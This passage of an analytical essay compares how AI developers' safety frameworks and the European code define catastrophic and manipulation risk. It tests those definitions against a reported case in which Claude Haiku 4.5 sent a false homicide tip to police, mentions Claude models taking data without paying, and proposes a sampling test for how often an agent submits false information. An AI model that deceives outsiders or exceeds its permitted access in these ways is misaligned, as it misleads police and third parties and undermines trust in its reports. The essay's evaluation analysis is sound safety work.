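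An influence campaign may use hundreds of accounts, each of which looks harmless, and only the company can see them together. A test of one model in one conversation would reveal little about such a campaign. However, a model's persuasiveness is not especially hard to measure before release, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured it in their experiments. Monitoring for campaigns will also tend to miss a single convincing email sent to an accounts clerk by an agent with an ordinary job.

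The definitions in the other documents also tend to focus on large-scale or high-stakes manipulation. The European code refers to distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Google DeepMind's framework, which added harmful manipulation in September 2025, covers models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes contexts, causing severe harm. Both documents at least require developers that follow them to consider manipulation, which a framework that omits persuasion does not. However, the European code's definition would usually exclude the case of a clerk persuaded to pay a false invoice, because one clerk is not a large population and, in most firms, is not a high-stakes decision-maker.

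### The police tip under each definition

The false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is a useful test case because nearly everyone would agree that an AI model should not have sent it. The table applies each definition to the tip as if the definition governed that model.

| Definition | Does the tip count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | No | It was not a catastrophe, and it came three days after the period covered |
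| SB 53, catastrophic risk | No | The harm was far too small, and a false tip is not on the list of conduct |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | The harm was far too small, and persuasion is not a tracked category |
| OpenAI's governance framework, loss of control | No | The crimes it names are murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| European code, harmful manipulation | Probably not | A detective may be a high-stakes decision-maker, but one stray message is hardly strategic |
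| Google DeepMind's framework, harmful manipulation | No | The tip was neither systematic nor severe in its effects |
| OpenAI's rules on disclosing incidents | Probably | They have no minimum level of harm |

Of the definitions of catastrophe, the governance framework's comes closest to covering a false report to the police, because its loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. But the category lists only four crimes, and knowingly giving the police false information, which is illegal in Pennsylvania and most other places, isn't one of them. The list would better fit the case in which Claude models got data without paying the fee, though neither case would be considered a catastrophe.

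Leaving out the tip is not a fault in any of these documents. They are meant to prevent mass casualties, and a definition of catastrophe that included a nuisance message would be a bad one. But the same companies have no comparable document for harms this small. Anthropic reported the tip afterwards, but it had never argued beforehand that such incidents would be rare.

### Is a narrow claim easier to check?

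Narrow safety claims can be defended in the same way as narrow theorems. A developer that had to argue about every possible harm would write either thousands of pages or a few pages of generalities, and reviewers might spend time on chatbot rudeness that they should spend on biological weapons.

With limited staff, it is right to start with the worst outcomes, partly because of their size. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, ten times the total cost of the 28,600 incidents above.

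Small incidents can also be evidence in an argument about large ones. The second of Anthropic's eight claims is about misalignment it already knows of, and a developer can learn from an invented witness statement how its model treats the truth when nobody is watching. A good safety case would therefore take account of the tip even though its top claim excludes the harm. This would not directly help the police, but they would receive fewer false tips if the developer fixed the cause.

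The defence depends on whether the narrow claims can be checked, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks that at present they mostly cannot. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she finds companies' claims about losing control of AI too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She adds that no company makes a set of public claims that covers all the important questions even about that one danger. Terms such as "somewhat likely" in the August report support her view, because a single failure would not show whether a safeguard had been somewhat likely to work.

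Cotra would prefer that investigators produce and publish more evidence rather than audit the claims companies now make. She wants outsiders to be able to reach their own view from a report instead of having to trust an evaluator's judgement. This would also help with scope, because readers with access to the evidence can ask about harms the developer never listed, which a rating alone doesn't let them do.

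The argument from checkability in fact favours small, frequent harms. Nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes by waiting for some to happen, so a safety case about them has to rely on proxy tasks, expert judgement and reasoning about what a model might hide. Everyday harms happen often enough to count. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its agent submits false information to outsiders in fewer than one in 10,000 web tasks. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no case in n independent tasks would be

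$$(1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 tasks. So 30,000 clean runs on representative tasks, checked by reviewers who can recognise a false statement, would support the claim at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins.

A developer could therefore do enough runs, but checking them is harder, because a reviewer has to know whether the words in a form are true, and Anthropic's own search for break-ins missed the tip. The tasks would also have to resemble what customers ask for, and the result would need repeating for each new model. Even so, the statistics are ordinary, and a developer could publish such a claim next to its argument about catastrophe without weakening either. The top claim would be modest enough for an outsider to test by giving the agent 30,000 forms to fill in and counting the lies.
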